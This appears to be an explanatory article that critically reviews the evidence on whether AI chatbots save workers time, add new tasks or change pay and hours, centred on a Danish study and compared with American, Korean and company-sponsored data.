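| Average saving across users | 8% have new tasks | 12.6% have new tasks | 17% have new tasks |
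|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 6.5 hours | 4.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 2% | 10 hours | 6.3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 3% | 15 hours | 9.5 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 4% | 20 hours | 12.7 hours | 9.4 hours |

Seven hours a week is almost as much as the largest saving the study could record for anyone, 7.5 hours for a daily user who saved over an hour a day. It is also more than the people with new tasks could have spent on them inside a chatbot. Users spent an average of 2.2% of their working hours using chatbots, or 88 hours a week per 100 users. Even if the 17 people with new tasks had accounted for all 88 hours, they would have averaged about five hours each. To reach seven, they would each have needed to spend at least two more hours on work away from the chatbot, such as editing its drafts or writing rules for its use.

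The calculation uses the same 3% time saving for both kinds of workplace, but users saved more where employers encouraged chatbots and less where they didn't. The true break-even point is therefore probably somewhat above seven hours with encouragement and below 15 without it.

The idea that new work used up the time saved also assumes that every new task took time away from useful work. Many of the new tasks were ordinary work that the employer presumably wanted, such as meeting customers or drafting text. If only checking, compliance and fitting AI into workflows count, perhaps 4% to 7% of users had new tasks, and each would need to spend 17 to 30 hours a week on them to use up the time saved by all users.

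Other assumptions make a full offset look less likely than it is. The calculation leaves out extra work that people didn't think of as a new task, such as reading a colleague's longer reports. It also leaves out non-users, who had some new work and no savings, but including them changes little. The average saving across the whole sample was a little under 2%, and 8.4% of all workers had new tasks, so the break-even point is about eight and a half hours.

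The biggest uncertainty is whether the savings were real. The 1.3% row shows the result if Danish workers overestimated their savings by as much as the most severe adjustment to the British civil servants' diaries implies. In that case, three or four hours of new work a week could be enough to use up the time saved, and someone who looks after a firm's chatbot could plausibly have that much. But the British adjustment had already deducted time spent on tasks people did only because they had Copilot. Deducting new tasks from the 1.3% would partly count them twice, so the row is best read as an extreme case.

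Teachers are the occupation where the headline could be right. They saved only 0.7% of their hours, or 28 hours a week per 100 users. If one in ten users had new tasks, roughly the share of teachers not using AI who reported added workload, 2.8 hours of new work a week for each of them would cancel the savings. Questioning pupils about suspicious essays and redesigning assignments could easily take that long.

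Marketing professionals, at the other end of the range, saved 6.1% of their hours. Even if 17% of them had new tasks, those workers would each have to spend over 14 hours a week on the tasks to use up the time the whole group saved.

### Does more work mean longer hours?

A marketing assistant who says that AI has added to her workload might mean that she now works until seven. She might also mean that she still leaves at four but writes eight product descriptions a day instead of five. Or she might still write five but find the day more tiring, because she has to catch the chatbot's mistakes in text that reads well.

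The Danish question fits the second meaning best, because the word it used, *arbejdsmængde*, literally means "amount of work" and the two positive answers were about having more tasks.

In the official records, users' hours did not change measurably compared with those of non-users. The records would miss most unpaid evening work, so they can't rule out longer hours for people on fixed salaries.

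The study provides almost no evidence on whether work became more demanding. The questionnaire listed possible benefits but no drawbacks, and it had no questions about stress, pace or concentration. A customer support worker who now takes fewer calls, but only from angry callers, might report no increase in workload.

Counts describes an eight-month study at a 200-person company by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Employees worked faster while also taking on a wider range of tasks and letting work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. In an extract from their Harvard Business Review article, reproduced by FlowingData (2026), the researchers describe people constantly switching between open tasks and checking AI output while feeling productive. Much of this would not show up in a survey limited to the amount of work.

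Employers can also add tasks by expecting more work. In a 2026 survey of American workers by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of those in workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more work since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. AI may not have caused this gap, since demanding employers may also be the ones that push AI hardest. Still, the gap fits the idea that employers often raise targets when AI saves time.

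New work "offsets" the time saved only if it adds nothing to what the employer gets. If the assistant uses her saved hour to write three more product descriptions, her employer has three more descriptions. If she spends the hour correcting the chatbot, she is just as busy, but her employer has gained nothing.

### Did workplaces absorb AI by reorganising tasks?

In the first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard attributed the lack of change in pay and hours to modest time savings and to how little of the gain reached wages. In 2026 they also argued that employers are adapting to AI by creating roles, reassigning responsibilities and putting people to work on training and oversight, and so have no need to change the total amount of labour they pay for.

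The idea draws on Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, in which automation takes tasks away from people while new tasks restore some of the demand for their labour. Suppose a firm has 100 office workers and a chatbot saves each of them 3% of their time. The firm then needs 97 people to produce what it did before. If AI also creates one full-time job's worth of checking and rule-writing, the firm needs 98. If cheaper production brings in enough customers to occupy another two people, it needs 100 again.

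The firm could also get back to 100 in other ways. AI-related chores might take up all three jobs' worth of saved time, in which case the headline about offsetting would be exactly right. Or there might be no chores, and the 100 people might produce about 3% more. Staff might also work at a gentler pace, or be wrong about having saved any time. Recorded hours would be flat in every case, so flat hours are consistent with new work using up the saved time but can't show that it did. Data on firms' output would help, but the study's revenue records stop in 2022.

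In the theory, new tasks are good for workers because someone has to be paid to do them. An employer hoping for savings may see them as overhead. Detecting AI-written homework creates a need for teachers' time, as the theory describes, but the pupils learn no more than they did when they wrote their own essays.

Humlum and Vestergaard write that their findings "support" theories of this kind. The findings show that new tasks appeared early and in all 11 occupations, as these theories require. A real test would compare the hours that chatbots removed with the hours that new tasks added, but the survey measured only the hours removed.

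Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that some firms may be in the low part of a "productivity J-curve". On such a curve, a major new technology brings little measured gain at first, or even a loss, because firms are spending time on training and reorganisation that raises productivity only later. On this view, a firm that uses its saved hours to connect a chatbot to its systems has invested them. Even if new work used up all the time saved in 2024, a large gain could follow in 2026.

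The study conjectures in its conclusion that stable hours and the rearranging of tasks reinforce each other. Workplaces that keep people's hours the same have to find other tasks for them, and finding those tasks removes the pressure to change hours. This is plausible but hard to test, because stable hours would be both a cause and a result.

Newer evidence suggests that some firms that may at first have found other work for the time AI saved later adjusted their number of workers as well. Bonin and colleagues found that by late 2025, smaller Danish firms that had adopted AI early were hiring fewer people than their earlier growth would have implied.

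### Do people who save more time get more new tasks?

Humlum and Vestergaard's most direct evidence that new work absorbed the time saved is a chart that groups users by how much of their working time they said chatbots saved. Groups with larger savings had a higher share of users with new tasks, whether or not employers encouraged chatbots. The comparison adjusts for occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that individual gains go into reorganised work, as when a manager gives someone who finishes early something else to do.

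In their written answers, a few people listed "taking over tasks due to freed-up time" among their new tasks. The coders counted these as non-AI tasks, which made up no more than 47% of new tasks in any occupation. Since only about one user in eight had any new tasks, at most about 6% of users can have taken on new tasks because AI freed up their time.

Heavier use may explain the rest of the pattern just as well. The estimated saving depends on how often someone uses a chatbot, so the chart partly shows frequency of use. A daily user who saves half an hour each time appears far to the right of a monthly user who saves the same half hour. Daily users also have more output to check and more prompts to refine, and they are the obvious people to ask when the office needs an AI tool set up. They could therefore have both large savings and new tasks without the savings having caused the new tasks.

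The new work may also come first and lead to the time savings. An IT support specialist whose manager puts her in charge of the company's chatbot will start using it every day, and will probably find more ways to save time with it. Or the link may come from how people answer surveys. Someone who is excited about AI may credit it with a large time saving and also describe ordinary parts of her job as new AI tasks.

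Humlum and Vestergaard also use this chart to make a different point. In a footnote to their discussion of whether workers overestimate the benefits of chatbots, they say the link between savings and new tasks is consistent with METR's trial, in which programmers believed they were faster with AI when they were slower. If people report large savings because they overlook the work that comes with AI, workplaces may have much less real saving to absorb. The chart is compatible with both readings.

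Comparing people who use chatbots equally often would be more informative. If those who save more minutes per day of use still had more new tasks, heavier use could not explain the link. The survey recorded both frequency and minutes, so Humlum and Vestergaard could check this with their existing data. To find out whether new work cancels the savings, they would also have to ask people how long the new tasks take.

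## Do other studies find that AI adds work?

Some studies outside Denmark have found that AI makes people busier in software companies, where they now do a wider range of tasks and have more code to check. The evidence that it lengthens the working day is much weaker, and in several surveys users say they work less.

### Longer hours in American time diaries

Danish employment records miss most unpaid evening work, but time diaries can include it. Government interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask people what they did the day before and log it in 15-minute intervals. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used these diaries to compare 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. They ranked occupations by how much a chatbot could help with their tasks, then checked whether working time had changed more in the highly ranked ones.

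Working time rose by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, and leisure fell by about as much. The difference is nearly 11% of the sample's average working week of 35.2 hours. The comparison adjusts for age, sex, education and family, and for changes that affected a whole industry or state.

An effect of that size is hard to believe. The diaries don't show who used AI, only who had a job in which it might be useful. In late 2024, about 22% of American workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and the share was presumably lower in 2023. If the share of users was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, and only users worked longer, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week. Non-users might also have worked longer, for example because they feared for their jobs, but hardly by enough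 to explain the result within a year.

Something other than ChatGPT probably contributed to the rise in hours. The most exposed jobs are largely office jobs, so anything that changed office work in 2023, such as the return from working at home, could look like an effect of ChatGPT. The sample also includes unemployed people, classified by their last job. If more of them found work in exposed occupations, average hours would rise even if nobody's working day got longer.

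Jiang and colleagues did exclude the unemployed as a check on a second analysis, which covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023, and the result held. In that analysis, they measured exposure by comparing job descriptions with AI patents. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. But chatbots were available for only the last year of that period, and the patents cover inventions such as video doorbells and lane detection for cars, so the analysis is better evidence about two decades of digital technology than about ChatGPT.

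### Do AI users work 90 minutes longer?

Headlines in November 2026 reported up to 90 minutes of extra work a day. The figure comes from *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), a press release from ActivTrak, which sells software for tracking what employees do on their computers. ActivTrak analysed the activity of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), workdays averaged between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for different groups of AI users and 7.6 hours for non-users.

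Tech Times UK mentions no adjustment for occupation, seniority or employer, so the people being compared may be very different. It also points out that employees who already work long days may be more likely to take up AI.

Even ActivTrak's lightest users, who used AI for less than ten minutes a day, had workdays at least 48 minutes longer than those of non-users. Such brief use could hardly create that much extra work. People who spend longer at a computer probably just have more occasion to use a chatbot.

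The 90 minutes also measure the difference in the span of the workday, which can include breaks. Heavy users did 18 minutes more work outside their scheduled hours than non-users, and in both groups this work made up about 32% of the day. If those two figures refer to time actually worked, heavy users worked around 50 minutes longer rather than 90.

ActivTrak's data on concentration are a little more informative. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day using AI, worked for an average of 38 minutes without interruption, compared with 48 for light users. They also switched between applications more often than non-users, but only about once more in an eight-hour day.

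ActivTrak's 2025 report put the difference in workday length between users and non-users at only eight minutes. Using AI may have become more demanding since then, but a change in the sample or in the definition of a user could easily produce such a jump. The 90-minute figure covers a small share of the people ActivTrak tracks. The company analysed 120,620 users at 1,009 organisations for *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026).

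Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI is better in principle, because it removes the effect of lasting differences between keen and reluctant employees. ActivTrak did this for 10,584 people at 376 companies, covering the 180 days before and after adoption. Fortune (2026) reported that their time on e-mail had doubled and that no type of activity took less time than before.

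The trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot found the opposite for e-mail. Participants started with nearly 12 hours of e-mail a week, and doubling this would leave them little time for anything else. ActivTrak may have found an increase because some people start using AI to cope with a bigger job, which would have increased their e-mail anyway. The Copilot trial assigned the tool at random, so its result deserves more weight.

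ActivTrak called its data "unambiguous" evidence that AI does not reduce workloads. But according to IT Brief New Zealand, the company also found that the share of employees classed as overutilised had fallen from 12% to 7%. AI users had 9% more days with a healthy level of activity than non-users.

### How AI can make the same day busier

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* gives a more convincing account of how AI could add work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, researchers at Berkeley, wrote it for Harvard Business Review, and the American Association for Physician Leadership also published it. They studied a 200-person American technology company from April to December 2025, observing employees in person two days a week, following the company's internal messages and conducting more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

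With AI, people took on tasks that their colleagues used to do. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers did engineering work. The company might otherwise have hired someone to do some of this work.

It also created work for the engineers. They had to correct the code, coach colleagues who were "vibe-coding" (having AI write software from a description in ordinary language), and finish changes those colleagues had left half done. Requests often came in a chat message or a quick visit to someone's desk. Handling them could take up much of an engineer's afternoon without her thinking of it as a new task to list in a survey.

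AI also made it easier to work during breaks. Employees typed requests at lunch, in meetings or while a file was loading, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desk so the AI could work while they were away. This hardly felt like work, but some later realised that their breaks no longer left them rested.

Third, people kept more tasks going at once. A programmer might write code by hand while AI produced another version, or run several agents in parallel. People also revived tasks they had put off, because AI could supposedly handle them in the background. They then had to keep switching their attention and checking what the AI had done.

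These habits reinforced each other. As fast work became normal, people felt pressure to keep up, relied more on AI and attempted more. One engineer had expected to work less but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

Much of this would not show up in a measure of hours. If a designer works through lunch, she does more work, but her workday stays the same length. On the other hand, typing an idea into a chatbot at nine in the evening takes a minute but could add several hours to a workday measured from the first activity to the last.

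Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison company and don't report how many hours or tasks AI added, so their study shows how work can grow, but not how often or by how much. Employees of a small technology company may also be unusually keen to experiment. They published the article while the research was still in progress.

Ye told Counts in an interview that they had not started with a hypothesis about whether AI adds or reduces work, which makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for. She was most surprised that people described momentum and new abilities when they talked about using AI from moment to moment, but sometimes felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. The same person could therefore truthfully report saving time on each task and having a heavier workload overall.

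Pressure to do more is fairly common outside that company too. In the October 2026 poll that Hubstaff paid for, 46% of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more work after they started using AI, EconoTimes reported. But the poll asked about expectations, and workers can meet higher expectations without working harder if AI makes them faster.

### Who checks the work that AI produces?

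Poor AI-generated work that a colleague has to fix is called "workslop". Most offices keep no record of this extra work, such as the half hour a marketing manager spends rewriting an assistant's AI draft. Software companies are an exception, because programmers usually submit each code change for a colleague to review, and the system keeps a record.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed such records for 802 programmers at a medium-sized software company, covering 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the target after ten months.

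| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active programmer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Days a month with recorded activity, per programmer | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |

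He and colleagues say that the load per reviewer doubled. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. But this calculation seems to include changes that no person reviewed. If the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, the number of human-reviewed changes per reviewer rose by roughly 60%.

Even that overstates how much careful checking people did. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company seems to have handled the large increase in code mainly by having people review it less closely and leaving more of the checking to AI.

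By contrast, reviewers in Chen and Stratton's study spent longer on code from AI agents. So whether AI adds work for reviewers depends partly on whether a company requires the same scrutiny as before.

Less scrutiny could postpone the work if it lets more errors through. He and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the number of bug fixes per programmer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. The records don't show whether these fixes corrected old errors or new ones that AI had introduced.

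The last two rows of the table suggest slightly longer working time. Programmers were active on about one more day a month, and He and colleagues estimate that these extra days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output. An extra day of recorded activity isn't always an extra day of work, though. Someone who used to spend Fridays in meetings may now also submit a small change that AI wrote, so the day counts as active.

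The before-and-after figures may also reflect other changes at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared how each programmer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed among programmers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically certain. The company also placed no limits on AI use and had set a public target, so a firm that only offers its staff a chatbot would probably see a smaller increase in work to check.

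### Evidence that people work less

A Korean survey provides the most detailed evidence that AI reduces work. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank. They asked how many hours people worked, excluding breaks and idle time, and how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took. They also asked how much people produced, with their output before AI set at 100.

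Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, working time had fallen by 3.8% on average. About half saw little or no change, and a few said they now worked longer. Across all workers, including non-users, the drop was 1.4%, the same as the time saving Bick and colleagues found in the United States in late 2024.

Suh and Oh conclude that people took most of the saved time as leisure while at work. They found that workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). They suggest that many salaried employees have a fixed amount to produce, so when AI helps them finish sooner, they can work at an easier pace. Workers who saved time also tended to say that AI had made them more satisfied with their jobs.

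The evidence for extra leisure is weaker than that conclusion implies. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, which would account for well under half of a 3.8% saving. It is unclear where the rest went. Output could also have risen despite the near-zero correlation. If everyone had produced 5% more regardless of how much time they saved, the correlation would still be zero. People's estimates of their own output are also probably too rough to reveal a moderate relationship.

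Still, the Korean result is a useful contrast with the Danish one, in which few users expected to spend saved time on breaks or leisure. The Koreans estimated hours instead, which may have made it easier to admit to slack time, but differences between Danish and Korean workplaces may also explain the contrast.

Late in 2026, 43% of directors and senior managers in a British survey for monday.com, which makes software for organising work, also said that AI had shortened their working day, according to Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026). Most ordinary workers disagreed that their own day had shrunk, according to the headline of Cawley's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (2026). Ingham's *AI has cut daily working time* (2026) reported that 87% of directors in the survey took employees' skill at prompting AI into account in appraisals,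 which gives those employees some reason not to leave early when AI saves them time.

Research by Zoom, the video-meeting company, found that workers used AI to get back about 30 minutes a day for themselves. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) describes people running errands and going to the gym during the workday. Zoom and monday.com sell AI tools, so they have an interest in showing that AI frees up time. ActivTrak and Hubstaff may benefit if managers worry about where their employees' time goes.

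Zoom's and ActivTrak's findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who goes to the gym at three and finishes her work at seven has a longer workday by ActivTrak's measure, even if AI saved her half an hour.

### Why does work grow in some places and shrink in others?

One likely reason is that some jobs have more work waiting than others. A software company nearly always has another feature to build or an old fault to fix, so a programmer who finishes early can start on something else, while a clerk who finishes the day's applications may have none left to process. This explanation fits the growth at the American technology companies and Suh and Oh's explanation of the Korean results. It also fits the Danish teachers, few of whom expected to use saved time to do more of the same task.

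Who decides how to use the saved time also matters. Company directors can often end their own day early, but their staff may need permission. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management had announced that it wanted twice as many changes, so programmers could not easily do less work just because they coded faster.

But work can grow without explicit targets. Ranganathan and Ye found that people took on more by choice, at least at first, because the new tasks were interesting and AI made them seem easy. Work that one person does out of enthusiasm can then become a requirement for everyone. People might be excited about AI when surveyed in the first months and tired when surveyed a year later, even if their tasks hadn't changed.

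Workers' bargaining power may matter too. In Jiang and colleagues' diary study, the link between AI exposure and longer hours was stronger where a few employers dominated the local job market and where companies faced more competition for customers. They attribute this to workers in a weak position being unable to insist on taking a share of the gains as free time. By this reasoning, AI should lengthen the working day less in Denmark, where collective agreements cover most workers. But this prediction has the same weaknesses as the diary study, and none of these studies compares the two countries directly.

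AI is also more likely to reduce work overall when its output needs little checking by anyone else. Someone who uses Copilot to get through her inbox faster probably doesn't create work for a colleague, but if she uses AI to write code in a language she doesn't know, an engineer has to find the mistakes. In the Korean survey, the time that users themselves saved also depended on the task. They saved the most on problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%, but 10 of the 156 tasks took longer with AI, mainly dealing with customer complaints and coordinating physical work.

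The tools also differed. The clearest cases of growing work come from software companies in 2025 and 2026, where people had AI agents that could work in the background. Few of the Danish respondents could have had several agents running at once in late 2024, so the Danish survey may understate how much extra checking and multitasking agents will bring if they spread to ordinary offices.

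## Did AI users' pay or recorded hours change?

Neither pay nor recorded hours changed measurably. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users in the Danish study earned more than comparable non-users, but the gap predated chatbots and had not widened. Their recorded hours, which leave out most unpaid overtime, had not diverged from non-users' hours either. The results rule out a large average effect on pay, but not a rise of a few tenths of a percent, which is about what employers would normally pass on to workers from a 3% time saving.

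### Comparing changes in pay

Suppose accountants who use chatbots earn 10% more than accountants who don't. Chatbots may have raised their pay, or well-paid accountants may be keener to try new software. A method called difference-in-differences helps to separate these explanations by comparing how much each group's pay changed. In this invented example, pay is in kroner a month:

| | November 2022 | December 2024 | Growth |
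|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 44,000 | 47,520 | 8% |
| Non-users | 40,000 | 42,800 | 7% |

Users' pay grew by one percentage point more, so the method gives an estimated AI effect of one point, far less than the 10% gap. This estimate is correct only if users' pay would have grown by 7% without AI, as non-users' pay did. If users' pay had already been growing half a point a year faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, the extra point would continue that trend, and the effect of AI would be about zero.

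Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with people in the same occupation who had never used a chatbot for work and whose employers did not encourage it. They excluded non-users whose employers did encourage it, because AI might have changed everyone's work in those workplaces. Their charts start in January 2021, so they show almost two years of pay before ChatGPT's release.

In simplified form, their month-by-month regression is:

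Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the logarithm of worker i's earnings in month t. On this scale, a difference of 0.02 means about 2%.
- αᵢ is a constant for each worker. It absorbs whatever stays the same about them, such as their schooling.
- Xᵢ stands for the worker's occupation, age, sex and potential experience in 2022, and λₜ lets the pay of people with those characteristics move differently each month. If all lawyers got a rise in April 2024, this term would pick it up.
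- Aᵢ is 1 for users and 0 for the comparison group.
- βₜ is the result. It measures how much more users' pay had changed since November 2022 than the pay of comparable non-users.
- εᵢₜ is everything else, such as a one-off bonus.

They also ran a pooled version, which has one β for 2023 and one for 2024 instead of one for each month. It includes a straight-line trend for users, so that faster growth that began before ChatGPT isn't counted as an effect of AI.

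### What the records show

Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than the comparison group, and other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT, and neither changed noticeably afterwards. The pooled estimates rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2%, and the month-by-month estimates rule out effects larger than 3%.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable change in hourly pay, recorded hours or the chance of having a job. Shorter hours were therefore not offsetting a rise in hourly pay.

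Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1993, Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work earned more than those who didn't. In 1997, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that German workers who used pencils also earned more. The pencils are unlikely to have raised their pay. Better-paid people tend to do work that involves such tools, which also seems to explain the 4% and 9% gaps among the Danes.

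Pay had not changed measurably even among people who used a chatbot daily, saved over an hour on days of use, or had new AI-related tasks. It also had not changed measurably for people who started using chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's launch, or for those whose employers encouraged use and provided a chatbot and training. No occupation showed a statistically significant effect, although the margins of error for single occupations are wide.

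The survey also included the question "Have AI chatbots affected your labor earnings?", and 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said they had not. The average effect users reported was below 0.5% in every occupation and slightly negative for journalists. People can't know what they would have earned without AI, but most would probably have noticed a pay rise that their manager linked to it.

The 3% bound is safer than the 2% one. The pooled regression estimates the users' trend over the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT, so if AI had raised pay gradually, the regression would have counted part of that rise as trend and underestimated the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard say this happened with changes of occupation, where the month-by-month estimate reaches about 4% by December 2024 but the pooled estimate for that year is only 1.3%.

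### Why did the first version say 1%?

The bound in Humlum and Vestergaard's first version was tighter, at 1%. For the later one, they added six months of records and changed the analysis:

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | All non-users | Non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots |
| Constant for each worker | No, only one for users as a group | Yes |
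| Pooled estimate | One for the whole period after ChatGPT | Separate ones for 2023 and 2024 |
| Pooled estimate rules out effects above | 1% | 2% |
| Month-by-month estimates rule out effects above | 2% | 3% |

The smaller comparison group probably explains little of the difference. Judging by the survey's figures, it leaves out fewer than a fifth of non-users.

Splitting the pooled estimate by year probably mattered more, because each year's figure uses less data. The 2024 estimate also covers months further from ChatGPT's launch, so a small error in the users' trend has more time to build up. If the trend is wrong by half a point a year, the estimate is off by about half a point after one year and a full point after two.

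The month-by-month bound also rose, which splitting the pooled estimate can't explain. The extra months may have contributed, since workers' pay diverges over time for many reasons. By December 2024, the changes in individual workers' earnings since ChatGPT's launch had a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points, even after adjustments for occupation, age, sex and experience.

### How much of the time saved reached workers' pay?

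The first version also included an estimate that only 3% to 7% of users' productivity gains reached their pay, a share economists call the "pass-through". Humlum and Vestergaard calculated it by comparing each user's survey answers about time saved and the effect on pay, rather than from the earnings records.

Among users in the same occupation, those who reported larger time savings also reported slightly larger effects on pay. People who saved an extra 10% of their hours reported that AI had raised their pay by about 0.3% more, or 0.7% more if their employer encouraged chatbots.

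Average answers give a similar result. Users with encouragement saved 3.6% of their hours and thought AI had raised their pay by 0.19%, which is about 5% of the percentage time saving. Users without encouragement saved 2.2% of their hours and thought AI had raised their pay by 0.05%, or about 2% of the time saving.

Both answers come from the same person, so an enthusiastic respondent may exaggerate both, which would make the link look stronger than it is. The rough answer bands for time savings introduce errors that tend to make the link look weaker. Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about the estimate because the earnings records aren't precise enough to confirm it. In their later summary for general readers, they say it is an open question whether productivity gains will eventually reach pay.

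Normally, only a small share of a change in productivity passes through to pay. The study's first version cites Swedish research in which workers' pay reflected 26% of productivity changes specific to them and 10% of changes that affected their whole firm. Other estimates for firm-wide changes range from 5% to 15%.

At those rates, a 3% time saving would raise pay by between 0.15% and 0.8%, even if all the saved time went into useful work. Neither version of the study could detect an effect that small. The finding is strong evidence that workers did not receive most of the gain as pay, but it is also what one would expect if the gain was real and employers passed on the usual share.

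### Users changed occupation more often

The only effect in the records was on occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard took each person's occupation in December 2024 and checked how many hours they had worked in it in earlier months. A clerk who had been a shop assistant until 2023 would have no clerical hours in November 2022 and full-time clerical hours two years later.

By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users had. If everyone worked full time, this would mean that about four more out of every 100 users than out of every 100 non-users had moved into their occupation since ChatGPT's launch. The gap was largest in IT support and appeared to some extent among office clerks. It was absent among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of formal education.

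Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter new occupations by giving them expertise they lack. Someone starting in IT support could ask ChatGPT how to fix a printer problem that an experienced colleague would recognise at once. But they acknowledge that changing jobs may also lead people to use chatbots, because they have a lot to learn.

The researchers argue that the flat trend before ChatGPT makes the link more likely to be real, because more restless people would have changed occupation more often before 2022 too. This reasonably answers the worry about restless people, but it doesn't show that AI caused the moves. If newcomers to an occupation are keener on chatbots, the gap would also start to open around the end of 2022, because someone who entered IT support in 2021 was no longer new when ChatGPT arrived, while someone who entered in 2024 could use it from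 the first day.

The earnings of AI users who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes who had a job in both November 2022 and December 2024. The gap may reflect the switch rather than AI use, because most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation and people often change occupation for better pay. A comparison with non-users who also switched would be fairer, but the published table doesn't include one. The table also doesn't adjust for age, though young workers' pay usually grows faster.

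The definition of a switcher may inflate the figure further. Humlum and Vestergaard counted users as switchers if they had increased their hours in their December 2024 occupation since November 2022. Taken literally, this includes a law student who worked ten hours a week at a firm in 2022 and joined it full time after graduating. Her earnings would have risen sharply even though she had stayed in law.

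On average, switchers moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful. The move to better-paid occupations accounts for only about three of the 12 points. These moves partly reflect how the sample was chosen, because everyone in it worked in one of the 11 highly exposed occupations by the summer of 2024. An office clerk who used ChatGPT and then became a bus driver in 2023 would not be in the survey.

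Even if AI had caused all four extra moves per 100 users, and each had raised earnings by 12%, the average user's earnings would have risen by only about 0.5%. The study could not have detected a rise that small in overall pay.

### How reliable is the comparison?

Workers choose whether to use a chatbot. The comparison would overstate the benefit of AI if ambitious people who were about to get promoted anyway were more likely to use one, and understate it if people turned to chatbots because they were struggling to keep up. The constant for each worker removes lasting differences in ability, but not changes that happened to begin after November 2022.

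Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with all the others, whether or not they used one, because an employer's policy depends less on any one person's career prospects. The two groups' pay still didn't diverge. This check is less able to detect an effect, because encouragement raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot by only 36 percentage points. If using one raised pay by 3%, encouraged workers would have gained only about 1% more than the others on average.

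The method measures only how users fared relative to non-users, so it misses any effect common to both groups. If AI made accountants less scarce and held back every accountant's pay by 2%, the difference between users and non-users would still be zero. Economists call this undetected common effect the "missing intercept".

Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think it was small. Almost no non-users said that AI had affected their pay. Non-users in workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared much like those elsewhere. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings also stayed at about 20%. That last check is fairly crude, since a 3% fall in pay across all 11 would have lowered the share only to about 19.5%.

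The researchers also use an economic model in which AI affects non-users only by changing users' output and hiring. The measured effects on users' pay and workplace employment were close to zero, so the model implies that non-users were hardly affected. But the model assumes that pay rises in line with productivity, and infers users' extra output from the change in their pay. If employers kept most of the gain, as the first version's pass-through estimate implies, users could have produced more without earning more, and the model would miss the effect on their competitors. It also leaves out employers who hold back pay rises because they expect AI to replace staff later. The survey answers are therefore better evidence than the model.

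Two years may also be too short for pay to respond. Most workers in these occupations negotiate pay once a year, so someone who started using ChatGPT in mid-2023 may have had only one or two chances to ask for a raise by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that early users' pay had not grown faster than other workers' pay, and that they saw no sign of an effect growing month by month.

Later data also show little effect on pay so far. Bonin and colleagues found that wages at Danish firms that adopted AI early had not responded by late 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found in American data through mid-2026 that adjustment to AI was showing up mainly in employment, with little sign of it in base pay. That finding describes trends in exposed occupations and doesn't establish what caused them. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, found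 the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive.

### An American study that found higher pay

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, reached a different result. They used American survey data from January 2010 to August 2025 and counted an occupation as exposed if the share of its tasks that appeared in people's requests to the chatbot Claude was above the median for occupations. After ChatGPT's launch, earnings in exposed occupations rose by an extra $89 a week at 2010 prices, while unemployment did not change measurably.

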